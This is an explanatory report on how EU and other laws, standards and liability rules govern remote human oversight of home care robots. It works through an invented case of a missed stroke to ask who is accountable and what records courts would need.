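A company can also make such decisions in advance for everyone. According to Road to VR, NEO may not pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy, and SMARTmania reports that 1X blocks cooking altogether at first. A resident can learn about fixed limits before she agrees to the robot, and they don't depend on what one operator thinks of her. But under these limits, even a lucid resident cannot have the robot bring her a hot cup of tea.

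## What do laws and standards require of remote oversight?

European law has so far let manufacturers decide how people supervise a robot remotely, much as 1X decides for itself that NEO may not pick up anything hot. This will change on 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Machines that manufacturers placed on the market before then under the old rules can stay on sale, according to a list of corrected dates from IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software and training.

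The 2006 directive assumed that every moving machine had a driver, who rode on it, walked beside it or guided it by remote control, so it set no requirements for machines without one. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) gives this gap as one reason for replacing the directive. The new Regulation sets such requirements and gives a role to a person called the supervisor.

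### What a supervisor can see and do

Under the Regulation, an autonomous mobile machine is one whose essential safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement. A supervisor monitors it remotely, though not necessarily all the time. The supervisor's role resembles that of an operator who connects when a care robot sends a help request.

Where relevant, the manufacturer has to build in a "supervisory function". It must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert her to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require her to step in. She can use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands may work only while she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational.

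Read literally, that last condition also applies to stopping, so an operator whose camera picture has frozen could not use this function to stop the robot. The drafters probably did not intend this.

MoveCare's web page would probably not have met the requirement for an accurate view, since its map showed only the software's estimate of the robot's position. But the requirement is about the machine, so a supervisor could see exactly where the robot was and still not know whether the woman beside it was ill.

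Silent failures also make the duty to alert the supervisor harder to meet than it looks. The Regulation sets no maximum rate for missed failures or false alarms.

The rule with the largest practical effect may be that the machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. The Regulation doesn't define "active". If it means connected, a care robot would have to stop whenever the resident's broadband failed, and she would get no reminders or drinks from it until the connection came back. If it means switched on and ready to reconnect, the robot could keep working. The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the Regulation, but the guide's notes on autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished in November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

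A manufacturer cannot rely on a supervisor instead of sensors, because the robot's control system must perform the safety functions itself, even while following the supervisor's orders. An autonomous machine must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect people, pets and dangerous obstacles nearby, or do both. A resident's living room cannot be a protected enclosure, so a home robot must be able to detect people, pets and dangerous obstacles. Care-O-bot 3's floor-level lasers missed raised obstacles, so they would probably not be enough.

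### When the operator takes the controls

An SRS operator marks a book, positions the gripper and approves the arm's path. These actions go beyond what a supervisor may do, which is to stop or start the machine or move it to safety. The Regulation has a separate role, the driver, for someone responsible for a machine's movement, including by remote control. An operator therefore seems to start an intervention as a supervisor and become a driver when she takes control. However, it is unclear whether moving only the arm of a parked robot counts as driving.

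A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal or if it detects a fault in a safety-related part. It must also stop if it receives no validation signal "within a specified time". Checking for this regular signal between robot and centre would detect a dropped connection, but the Regulation does not set how long the machine may wait for it. While waiting, a robot moving at 0.4 metres per second would travel 20 centimetres in half a second and two metres in five seconds.

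Stopping immediately suits a robot crossing a hallway better than one supporting a person. The Regulation's general rules leave some room for other responses. Losing or regaining a connection must not create a hazardous situation, and the machine must not start unexpectedly. An emergency stop may trigger protective movements where necessary. A manufacturer could use these rules to justify an arm that withdraws from a resident's face instead of freezing there.

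A machine that lifts people must not let its load fall or creep dangerously when the power fails or the operator stops operating it. As a general rule, the person on the carrier (the part that holds her) should have up and down controls that override all others except the emergency stop. This would be a strong protection against a remote operator, but it is difficult to apply to a robot that lifts a frail woman in its arms, since she may be unable to reach or understand the controls. The chapter on lifting people does not require a carer in the room.

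Some of the other rules would make handovers safer. Only one control position may work at a time, apart from the stop controls, so a relative and an operator could not steer simultaneously. A control that can do several things must clearly display the chosen action and require confirmation where necessary, which could prevent the stray clicks that were possible on the Örebro robot. Manufacturers must also avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration, so a design that depends on an operator watching an uneventful picture for an hour would be hard to justify.

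### Does the Regulation reach a home care robot?

A care robot with wheels or an arm easily fits the definition of machinery, which covers powered assemblies of linked parts with at least one moving part. It may still be excluded if it is a household appliance intended for domestic use and is covered by EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. 1X could argue that NEO is such an appliance, because it folds laundry, connects wirelessly and is sold for domestic use only. The exclusion does not extend to electrically operated furniture, such as a motorized armchair.

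The Regulation does not define "household appliance". Compliance Gate's *List of Products covered by the Machinery Regulation* includes service robots, but this is a commercial website's interpretation and has no legal weight. The case for covering a care robot is stronger if its maker sells it for use in a care home or for steadying or lifting people, which no ordinary appliance does. It is doubtful whether the Regulation covers a robot that only fetches and tidies in a private flat. It would be odd if the same model had to meet the supervisor rules in a care home but not in the home of someone living alone, where nobody else is there to stop it.

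Research robots are also excluded, but only if they are specially built for temporary use in laboratories. The old directive had the same exclusion, and the European Commission's guide to that directive limits it to equipment that goes out of use when the research project ends. A resident's flat is not a laboratory, so a university that repeated the MoveCare trial after January 2027 probably could not rely on the exclusion. The definition of a manufacturer includes an organization that builds a machine and puts it into service for its own use.

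The Regulation places its main duties on those who make and sell machines, so an oversight service that only operates robots has few. But a service that adds remote arm control to a robot sold without it may have made what the Regulation calls a substantial modification, meaning a change the manufacturer did not plan that creates a new hazard and requires new protection. The service would then take on a manufacturer's duties for that change.

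### When AI law applies

Most requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply only to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. A care robot's software can fall into this class because of the product it belongs to. As adopted, the Act sets two conditions for this: the software must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and an outside body must have to assess that product before sale.

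The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the first condition in July 2026. A safety component is now one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. According to the preamble, software intended solely for convenience or user assistance does not perform a safety function. The program that detects a resident in the robot's path is clearly a safety component. A model that moves the arm to serve soup is harder to classify because its purpose is convenience, but it seems to meet the second half of the definition because its failure could scald someone.

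On the second condition, minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, confirm that some categories of machinery always need an outside assessment. One of these is machinery in which "self-evolving" machine-learning systems ensure safety functions. It is unclear whether this includes machinery whose neural network stops learning before it leaves the factory. IBF Solutions reports that draft guidance on AI-supported safety functions did not have its drafting group's full approval by October 2026.

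Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The article specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The Örebro participants who missed a hazard but felt well informed had a related problem.

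However, since the Omnibus, Article 14 no longer applies directly to a care robot that counts as high-risk only because it is machinery. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to a list of laws whose products are exempt from nearly all of the AI Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows how few articles still apply to these products. Instead, the Commission has to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation that must apply by 2 August 2028. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle avoid a second assessment under the AI Act.

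This makes sense for manufacturers, but it may leave a gap at the oversight centre. The Commission must carry over the requirements for the design of high-risk systems, including Article 14, and for quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The list does not include Article 26, which requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. EU machinery law would therefore require a robot's maker to make good oversight possible, but would not require the service to assign competent people to it.

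The weaker duty in Article 4 requires organizations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but not to guarantee any particular level. Read literally, the exemption also has an odd effect here, because it removes this duty for high-risk machinery but not for a low-risk robot that only chats.

The centre's own software could be high-risk for a different reason. The AI Act lists certain sensitive uses, including AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending first responders. An oversight service that used AI to decide which fallen resident should get an ambulance first would probably be covered, but a program that only sorts requests about lost books would not. The Omnibus postponed the rules for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

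### When the robot is a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a robot is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease, or compensating for an injury or disability. Carrying a glass of water to someone with Parkinson's disease doesn't make a robot a medical device, but a walking trainer sold for rehabilitation very probably is one. Giraff-X's memory questions could have made it a medical device if a company had sold them as a way to detect cognitive decline.

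The classification matters for oversight because medical devices stay on the list of products to which the AI Act applies directly. If a device needs an outside assessment and either is an AI system or contains AI as a safety component, its maker will have to comply with Article 14 and the oversight service with Article 26. The Commission may limit Article 14 where medical law already gives equal protection, but this power does not cover Article 26. Two robots with the same software and operators could therefore carry different staffing duties, depending on the purpose their makers stated.

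Under the transition rules, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a medical robot before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Robot software changes often, so disputes over what counts as a significant change seem likely.

### What the standards add

Standards are voluntary, but following them can have a legal benefit in the EU. If the Commission cites a standard under the new Machinery Regulation, a robot that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. As of April 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its first decision citing standards under the Regulation, according to the Machinery Expert Group's minutes.

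ISO 13482 is the standard most likely to apply to care robots. Its 2014 edition covers the safety of three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants that fetch and carry, physical assistants such as exoskeletons, and machines that carry people. It excludes medical devices. ISO has been revising the standard and widening it to cover service robots in general, and Compliance Gate already lists it under the broader title. A care provider that sees ISO 13482 on a certificate should ask which edition the manufacturer used and whether the tests included remote control and a lost connection.

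The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 63310, published in 2025, sets performance criteria for robots that support older people in connected homes. These criteria help buyers compare what robots can do, but a robot that performs well in a test can still request help when no one is on duty to respond.

For alarm services, the European series EN 50134 covers alarm systems, including pendants and the units that connect them to a centre, while TEC Quality's British standard covers the service. The British standard is not a law, but a centre that breaks it can lose its certificate, and a council can make the certificate a condition of its contract. The standard would need to be adapted for robots, because it measures how fast a person answers a call, not how soon the robot is safe.

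### Britain, the United States and Japan

Great Britain's main rules on machinery, the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, implemented the old EU directive, so they too are written as if a moving machine has a driver. The benchmark available to a British oversight service is more developed for answering alarms than for supervising an autonomous robot.

In the United States, a company can generally sell a household robot without federal approval. It must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. If the robot's intended use is medical, the Food and Drug Administration regulates it instead. The agency already treats powered exoskeletons and patient lifts as medical devices. American rules resemble Europe's for robots with a medical purpose, but for ordinary home robots they rely much more on action after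 a problem appears.

Japan has gone further in connecting technology to staffing. Since 2021, its long-term care insurance rules have let some nursing homes employ fewer night staff if they have monitoring sensors for every resident and meet other conditions. The rule covers staff in the building, so it is only an analogy for remote oversight, but it shows that a government can make staffing levels a condition of using monitoring technology. It also carries a risk, because a home with fewer night staff depends more on its sensors working.

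### One checklist across the rules

The table compares two EU laws with the British alarm standard. The AI Act column applies only where the Act covers the robot or the centre's software directly.

| | Machinery Regulation | AI Act (high-risk rules) | TEC Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | A supervisory function where relevant, but no number of people | Competent overseers with authority and support, but no number | Enough staff to meet the answering benchmark |
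| Operator training | Manufacturer must say whether users need particular training | Overseers need the necessary training, with no set hours | Managers review at least two calls a month per handler |
| Response time | None for the operator; the robot stops if a validation signal is late | None | 97.5% of calls within 60 seconds, 99% within 180 |
| Lost connection | Must not create a hazard, and nor must reconnection | General duty of robustness | Centre must identify the alarm and contact the person by a deadline |
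| Logs | Safety-related decisions for one year, software versions and "intervention" data for five | Users keep automatic logs for at least six months | Call reviews depend on recordings or notes |

The rules are most specific about a lost connection. The Regulation protects the resident from the robot, while the alarm standard ensures that somebody notices she is cut off. Both are needed, because a robot that stops safely in the kitchen when the connection fails complies with the Regulation, but stopping does not bring help to a resident lying on her bedroom floor.

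Neither of the EU laws sets a ratio of robots to operators, a minimum number of operators on duty at night or a time limit for answering a help request. A single figure would be a poor fit for a law about machines, because requests differ in urgency and some robots need help more often than others. A better rule would require a service to publish a time limit for emergencies and prove that it has the staff to meet it. National governments could introduce this rule themselves, because Article 5 of the Machinery Regulation lets each country set its own requirements to protect people who use machinery, as long as those requirements don't force design changes that conflict with the Regulation.

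The required logs may not show a family what happened on a particular night, even though logging seems to be the best-regulated item. The five-year record covers versions of the safety software and data about an "intervention". The Regulation uses that word both for tampering with or changing a machine's software and for a supervisor stepping in, so it is unclear whether the record must show an operator taking control. Manufacturers dislike the requirement. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone it because the necessary standards would not be ready in time, but the Omnibus in July did not postpone it.

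The one-year record covers the safety-related decisions of self-evolving systems. Both records are kept only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the Regulation's requirements. Neither rule clearly requires a record of when the robot asked for help, when an operator opened the picture, or what the operator did next. An oversight service that wants to be sure it has this information will have to keep its own log.

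## Who is accountable when nobody acts in time?

An oversight service would most need its own log after a night like this invented one. A woman of 84, living alone in Germany in 2027, has a stroke at 01:00 and falls beside her bed. Ten minutes later her robot drives past on its round. Its software classifies her as resting, and because the robot is on its quiet night setting, it doesn't ask whether she is all right. It passes again at 02:10, detects that she has not moved, and sends a help request marked as routine.

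Two operators are on duty. One is keeping another resident company until a responder arrives, and the other is working through a list of requests about stuck robots. The second operator opens this request at 02:50, sees the woman on the floor and rings for an ambulance within a minute. The woman survives, but she is paralysed on one side and can hardly speak. The robot's mistake delayed help by an hour, and the queue delayed it by another 40 minutes. The mistake was a silent failure, so nobody at the centre had any reason to look until 02:10.

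### Six parties and one delay

The manufacturer had the most control. It chose the cameras and the software, offered the quiet setting, decided which requests count as routine, and can still change most of this with an update. It could have tested the robot with people lying on bedroom floors to find out how often the software mistakes a fall for rest. It owed the woman a robot as safe as people are entitled to expect, and it should have kept looking for faults after the sale.

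A separate company supplied the program that detects whether someone is resting. The company knew which pictures it had used for training, so it could have known if few of them showed older people on the floor in the dark. But it had no say in how the robot used the program's output. Its main duty was to tell the manufacturer where the program was unreliable.

The oversight company decided how many operators worked at night, how the list was ordered, and when an operator could break off a routine job. It owed residents enough staff to answer in time. Although it could not have known about the fall before 02:10, it could have learned from its own records how long requests had waited on other nights.

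The operator controlled only which request she opened next and what she did about it. On her list, the woman's request looked the same as one about a robot stuck behind a door. She owed residents ordinary care, and on these facts she seems to have given it. The judgement would be different if the request had read "resident has not moved for an hour" and she had left it until last.

Until the robot arrived, the care provider had sent someone to look in on the woman every night. The provider also knew that she had had a minor stroke the year before. Under *Urteil III ZR 168/19* (2021), a ruling by Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, a care home must take precautions against residents harming themselves if it seriously has to expect such harm, given the resident's physical or mental condition. A stroke at home is a different danger, but the same reasoning suggests that a provider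 that knows of the risk should check what the robot can detect before cancelling the night visits.

The woman's daughter chose the service, took the cheaper of two plans and switched on the quiet setting because the robot kept waking her mother. She could learn about the service only from the brochure and the care provider. She will probably feel guiltier than any of the others, but buying a service for a parent doesn't normally make someone legally responsible for running it. She would have more duties if a court had appointed her as her mother's legal representative.

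### Blame, explanation and payment

People who ask who was responsible may mean any of three things. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, which depends on what a person knew and could have done. Professional accountability means having to explain one's conduct to an employer, inspector or professional body and accept consequences such as retraining or dismissal. Legal liability usually means having to pay compensation, which the law sometimes requires even of a company that did nothing blameworthy.

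In the invented case, each of these could fall on somebody different. The operator has to account for the 40 minutes, and she may be able to do so fully by showing that she was helping other people in the order shown on her screen. The manufacturer may have to pay even if its engineers were careful. A manager at the care provider who skimmed the brochure and cancelled the night visits to save money might deserve the most blame but never appear in the lawsuit.

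An operator can also have a good explanation for a decision that has a terrible outcome. The operator who logged a call from the man with Huntington's disease as accidental had followed his protocol and could account for his decision, but his explanation was little help to the man's family.

### Is anyone to blame for what the software learned?

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine the usual way of assigning responsibility, in which the manufacturer or operator answers for what a machine does. If the machine learns its behaviour, they cannot in principle predict it, so in his view they cannot be held morally responsible or liable for it. He thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic and that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge the gap.

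If he is right, nobody is to blame for the first hour. The program derived from examples something like a rule that a person lying still on a bedroom rug is resting. No programmer wrote that rule, and nobody knew the program would misjudge this woman that night.

But blame does not usually require anyone to predict the particular mistake. A manufacturer can be blamed for ignoring the problem if it knows its software sometimes misses a fall and could measure how often. Some philosophers go further and deny that there is any gap in responsibility, arguing that whoever lets a machine act on her behalf accepts responsibility for its actions before it starts. This fits the manufacturer and the care provider, which both chose to rely on the robot and could have investigated the risk, better than it fits the daughter, who also put the robot to work but had no way to judge it.

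The stronger argument for a responsibility gap is that each of the six parties may have been only slightly careless, or not careless at all, so nobody deserves blame in proportion to the harm. This problem is real, but it has little to do with learning, since a learning machine only adds one more contributor. It can also happen in a hospital with no robots, where a tired doctor, a vague note and a broken printer together cause a patient's death.

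In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) was concerned that blame would fall on the wrong person. She examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish compared it to a human operator who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

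The night operator is an obvious person to hold accountable, because her name is next to the request and anyone can see that it waited 40 minutes. It is harder to see the robot's earlier mistake, which is recorded in a classification score, or the decision to employ two people at night, which is in the previous year's budget. If the company dismisses her and announces more training, it will appear to have acted, but the next operator will have the same list of requests and the same number of colleagues.

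Elish's idea can excuse too much, since almost any operator can point to a system that limited her. It works best as a warning to check what the operator could see and do before blaming her. Sometimes the check will show that she was at fault, as a German court found in the case of an alarm-centre employee discussed below.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, asked how to design systems so that responsibility does not disappear. They set two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts around it and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts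 moral responsibility for it.

The invented service fails the tracking condition twice. The robot did not respond to the woman's fall, and the list put a possible emergency behind stuck robots, which nobody at the company would have wanted. An operator was on duty throughout, so a human was formally in control, but that made no difference to the woman for 100 minutes. Whether the service meets the tracing condition depends on how the company was organized. If one manager knew both how often the software missed falls and how long requests waited at night, and had the authority to change something, the service may meet it. If different departments held the two figures, it probably doesn't.

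It is harder to say whose reasons the robot should track. The daughter wanted her mother to sleep, the mother may have wanted to be left alone, and both would have wanted the robot to wake her if she was lying on the floor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions don't determine how many needless awakenings are acceptable to catch one stroke. They are also conditions for design, so when a service doesn't meet them, the woman's family knows that something was wrong but not who should pay.

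### A German ruling on an alarm call

The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil III ZR 92/16* (2017) describes a real case from Berlin that is close to the invented one, though it involved a pendant-style alarm service and no robot. A man in his late seventies, with several serious illnesses and a high risk of stroke, paid €17.90 a month for the service's basic package. A more expensive package included key-holding and visits by specially trained staff.

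A man pressed his alarm at 12:20 on 9 April 2012. The employee who answered heard only groaning for almost seven minutes, with short breaks, and several attempts to ring him back failed. The alarm centre sent a guard from a security firm instead of calling an ambulance. The firm's staff had first-aid training and were allowed 45 minutes to arrive. The guard found the man on the floor, could not lift him and called a colleague. They put him on a couch and left. His carers found him two days later, paralysed on one side and unable to speak properly. Doctors diagnosed a stroke that was probably one to three days old.

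He sued the service for at least €40,000 for pain and suffering, plus his costs. He lost in the regional court, and after his death his daughters lost the appeal. The appeal judges thought that sending someone with first-aid training was enough for the basic package. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed. The service had promised to arrange appropriate help without delay, though it did not have to guarantee a rescue, and the only appropriate help for a seriously ill man who could only groan was an ambulance. The low price made no difference, and by the same reasoning, the daughter's choice of the cheaper plan in the invented case would not excuse a centre that ignored an obvious emergency.

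The recordings hurt the service badly. On the call to the security firm, the employee played down the emergency and laughed. Elish's idea should not excuse him, because he had all the information he needed. He was to blame, but he did not have to pay because the family sued the service.

The ruling matters most for who has to prove causation. Normally an injured person has to prove that the breach caused the harm, but nobody could say exactly when the man had his stroke or whether an ambulance would have prevented his paralysis. The Bundesgerichtshof applied a rule from medical cases, under which someone who grossly neglects a professional duty to protect life and health has to prove that the harm would have happened anyway. The court sent the case back for further findings on causation, so the ruling does not show whether the daughters received any money.

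### Negligence and contract

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused. The woman's lawyer could accuse the manufacturer of poor testing, the oversight company of poor staffing, and the care provider of cancelling the visits too readily. Causation would be hard to prove in each case. The oversight company could argue that the damage was done before 02:10, and the manufacturer could argue that she could still have recovered if the centre had answered at once.

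The Berlin ruling would help her less than it first appears. The employee there ignored signs that anyone should have recognized, while the operator in the invented case first saw the woman at 02:50 and acted immediately. To shift the burden of proof, her lawyer would have to show that the company was grossly negligent in how it organized its service. A year of ignored reports about 40-minute waits might show that, though having two operators on a normal night might not.

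Her lawyer could also compare the operators to lifeguards. In *Haftung für Badeunfall* (2017), the Bundesgerichtshof held that lifeguards must keep watching the water, with regular checks. It also dealt with the burden of proof after a grossly negligent failure to watch. But a lifeguard can see the whole pool, whereas the oversight company designed its service so that operators look only when a robot sends a request. Whether that design is careless depends partly on what the company told its customers. The comparison is much stronger if it promised "round-the-clock monitoring" than if it promised to answer requests.

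A contract claim starts from that promise. In German law it has an advantage over a negligence claim, because once the customer has shown a breach, the company has to show that it was not at fault. German courts treat such agreements as service contracts, which require careful work but not a particular result. The Bundesgerichtshof took this view of the Berlin alarm agreement and, in *Fernüberwachungsvertrag* (2018), of remote monitoring. The oversight company therefore breaks its contract if it promised an answer within three minutes and took 40, but not just because the woman was harmed.

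The daughter signed the contract, but her mother was injured. This probably does not defeat the claim, since German law can extend a contract's protection to someone it is plainly meant to protect. Naming the resident as a party from the start is still simpler. Subcontractors cause another difficulty. In the Berlin case, the court found the alarm service itself at fault, so it did not have to decide whether the service was also liable for the guards who left the man alone. A care provider that buys in remote oversight should expect the question of whether it is liable for the operators.

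### What changes with the new product liability rules

Under product liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly includes software. The woman could therefore claim against the robot's manufacturer and, if defective software made the robot defective, against the software supplier too. The supplier can avoid liability if the fault lay in the manufacturer's design or instructions, for example an instruction to treat anyone lying still at night as resting.

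A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users and, if the product's purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. The manufacturer of a robot sold to detect falls is therefore in a much weaker position than the manufacturer of one sold to fetch books, even if both robots run the same software. One missed fall may still not prove a defect, because no detector catches every fall, and the outcome could depend on how the manufacturer advertised the robot.

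The 40-minute wait in the queue is harder to bring under the directive, which covers a digital service if the product could not perform one of its functions without that service. The program that sorted the requests might count, but an operator's work and a company's staffing probably don't. According to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, the German bill covered digital services integrated into a product but generally not services as such. The woman would still have to rely on negligence or contract law for claims about the human side of oversight.

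This limit may matter less to her than to the companies. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person doesn't shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm. If missing the fall was a defect and a cause of her paralysis, the manufacturer cannot reduce her compensation by blaming the queue or the daughter's choice of the quiet setting. Her compensation can be reduced if she was at fault, but having a stroke is not a fault. The manufacturer also cannot limit its liability to her in its contract terms.

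### Getting the evidence

The woman cannot inspect the robot's software, so her claim depends heavily on what a court can make the companies disclose. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

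A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The safety-rule presumption may not help the woman, because the EU's rules on supervising machines mainly concern dangers from the machine. But if proof is excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with medical evidence that the stroke would have paralysed her even if help had come at 01:15.

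Germany goes further than the directive on disclosure. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can now also order third parties, including suppliers and service providers, to disclose evidence. If the woman sues only the manufacturer, the court could still order the oversight company to produce its queue records. However, a third party may refuse to reveal its own trade secrets, and its failure to disclose evidence does not create a presumption that the robot was defective.

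The directive also bears on Matthias's argument that learning machines are unpredictable. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the robot was under its control. Pointing to the robot's unpredictability may not be enough to prove this, because a few days of testing with people on bedroom floors might have revealed the fault. Manufacturers also cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from an update they controlled, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

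### Where the rules stood in December 2026

The new rules cover any product that a company first supplies or uses commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026. An official correction in May 2026 gives that date, so a robot first sold on 9 December is covered, although some law firms' summaries still use "after 9 December". A robot already on the market by 8 December stays under the old rules, even if it fails to detect a fall in 2030. Under those rules, lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

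A directive binds governments, which have to turn it into national law, in this case by 9 December 2026. Many were going to miss that deadline. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), written about two months before it, listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany then published its Act on 27 October. In Austria, public consultation on the justice ministry's draft ended on 12 November, but parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

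The delay could hurt residents in those countries, because they cannot sue a private company directly under the directive. Courts there have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but if an old law has no disclosure procedure, they may have little to interpret.

Great Britain keeps its own version of the 1985 rules, while Northern Ireland has to adopt the new ones. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed in October to treat software and AI systems as products. The Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 and expects to report late that year.

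### Which records would settle the facts

A court can only order the companies to hand over records that exist or that they can compile from existing information. In the hypothetical case, the court would need records from several companies.

| What the court needs to know | Record that would show it | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot detected at 01:10 | A short video clip or depth images, the program's scores, and the software version | Manufacturer or software supplier |
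| Why it did not speak to her | A history of settings, with who changed them and when | Manufacturer |
| When it asked for help, and how urgently | The request with its label, timed by both the robot and the centre | Manufacturer and oversight company |
| Why nobody answered for 40 minutes | The order of the list, who was on duty, and what each operator was doing | Oversight company |
| What the operator saw and did | Screen events, call recordings, and the time of the ambulance call | Oversight company |
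| What the companies knew beforehand | Test results, earlier missed falls, waiting times and complaints | All of them |
| Why the night visits stopped | The care plan and risk assessment | Care provider |

The video clip is the most important of these and the hardest to justify keeping. A log of the software's conclusions would repeat the mistake ("resident resting, 01:10") instead of revealing it. But a service that stored every picture would accumulate footage of people in their bedrooms. A reasonable compromise would be for the robot to overwrite its pictures after a day or two unless a help request or hospital admission triggers a hold. In this case, the 02:10 request would have preserved the pictures from the earlier pass.

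Synchronized clocks matter too. If the robot's clock is 20 minutes slow, a court could blame the queue for part of the robot's delay.

Under the disclosure rules, courts presume a defect when a defendant withholds evidence it has, but a company that kept no record of the night has nothing to withhold. The woman could still argue that the missing records made proof excessively difficult, but a company might decide it is safer to keep few records. A specific legal duty to log help requests and responses would remove that incentive.

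### Would the proposed remedies have helped?

One proposal is to name a single duty holder, an organization that answers to the resident for the whole time between a fall and a response. In the invented case, the manufacturer could deny responsibility for the queue, and the oversight company could deny responsibility for the missed fall. A duty holder would have had a reason to add the two delays together. It would need the power to demand better software and the money to pay for more operators, or it would take the blame for failures it couldn't prevent. The care provider is often the best choice because it knows the resident and picks the service, but a small provider may have little influence over a robot manufacturer. When a family buys the service directly, the oversight company is the more natural choice, and the contract should say so.

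Joint liability helps the woman get paid because, if several companies are liable for the same injury under the directive, she can claim the full amount from any one of them. The companies then divide the cost among themselves. National law determines whether this also works between a manufacturer liable for its product and an oversight company liable for negligence. The company at fault may not end up bearing the cost. For example, the directive lets a manufacturer make a binding agreement not to recover anything from a small software firm. The firm that trained the program badly might then pay nothing unless the woman sues it herself.

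Insurance protects her if a company goes bankrupt, which is a serious risk with young robot companies. The German parliament has asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for EU representatives of manufacturers based elsewhere, as well as a privately financed compensation fund. The resolution isn't binding, and it would not cover an oversight centre. Insurance can also make it easier for a company to tolerate a known risk. A third operator for eight hours every night means 2,920 paid hours a year, or about €88,000 at an assumed €30 an hour. If staying with two operators raises the premium by less than that, it is cheaper for the company to leave the queue as it is. An insurer could prevent this by making cover depend on waiting times, but it would need the company's records to check them.

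Incident reporting would probably protect future residents more than the other remedies would. Suppose each of a centre's 200 residents falls once a year and the software misses one fall in 50. The centre would have about four missed falls a year, which staff could easily dismiss as bad luck. Ten such centres with the same robot would have about 40, and if they reported them to one body, the pattern would be hard to overlook. The reports would have to include near misses, such as when a resident gets up by herself after an hour on the floor, because these reveal the same fault as the case of the woman with the stroke. But the robot will have recorded that resident as resting, so the centre will learn of her fall only if someone asks her.
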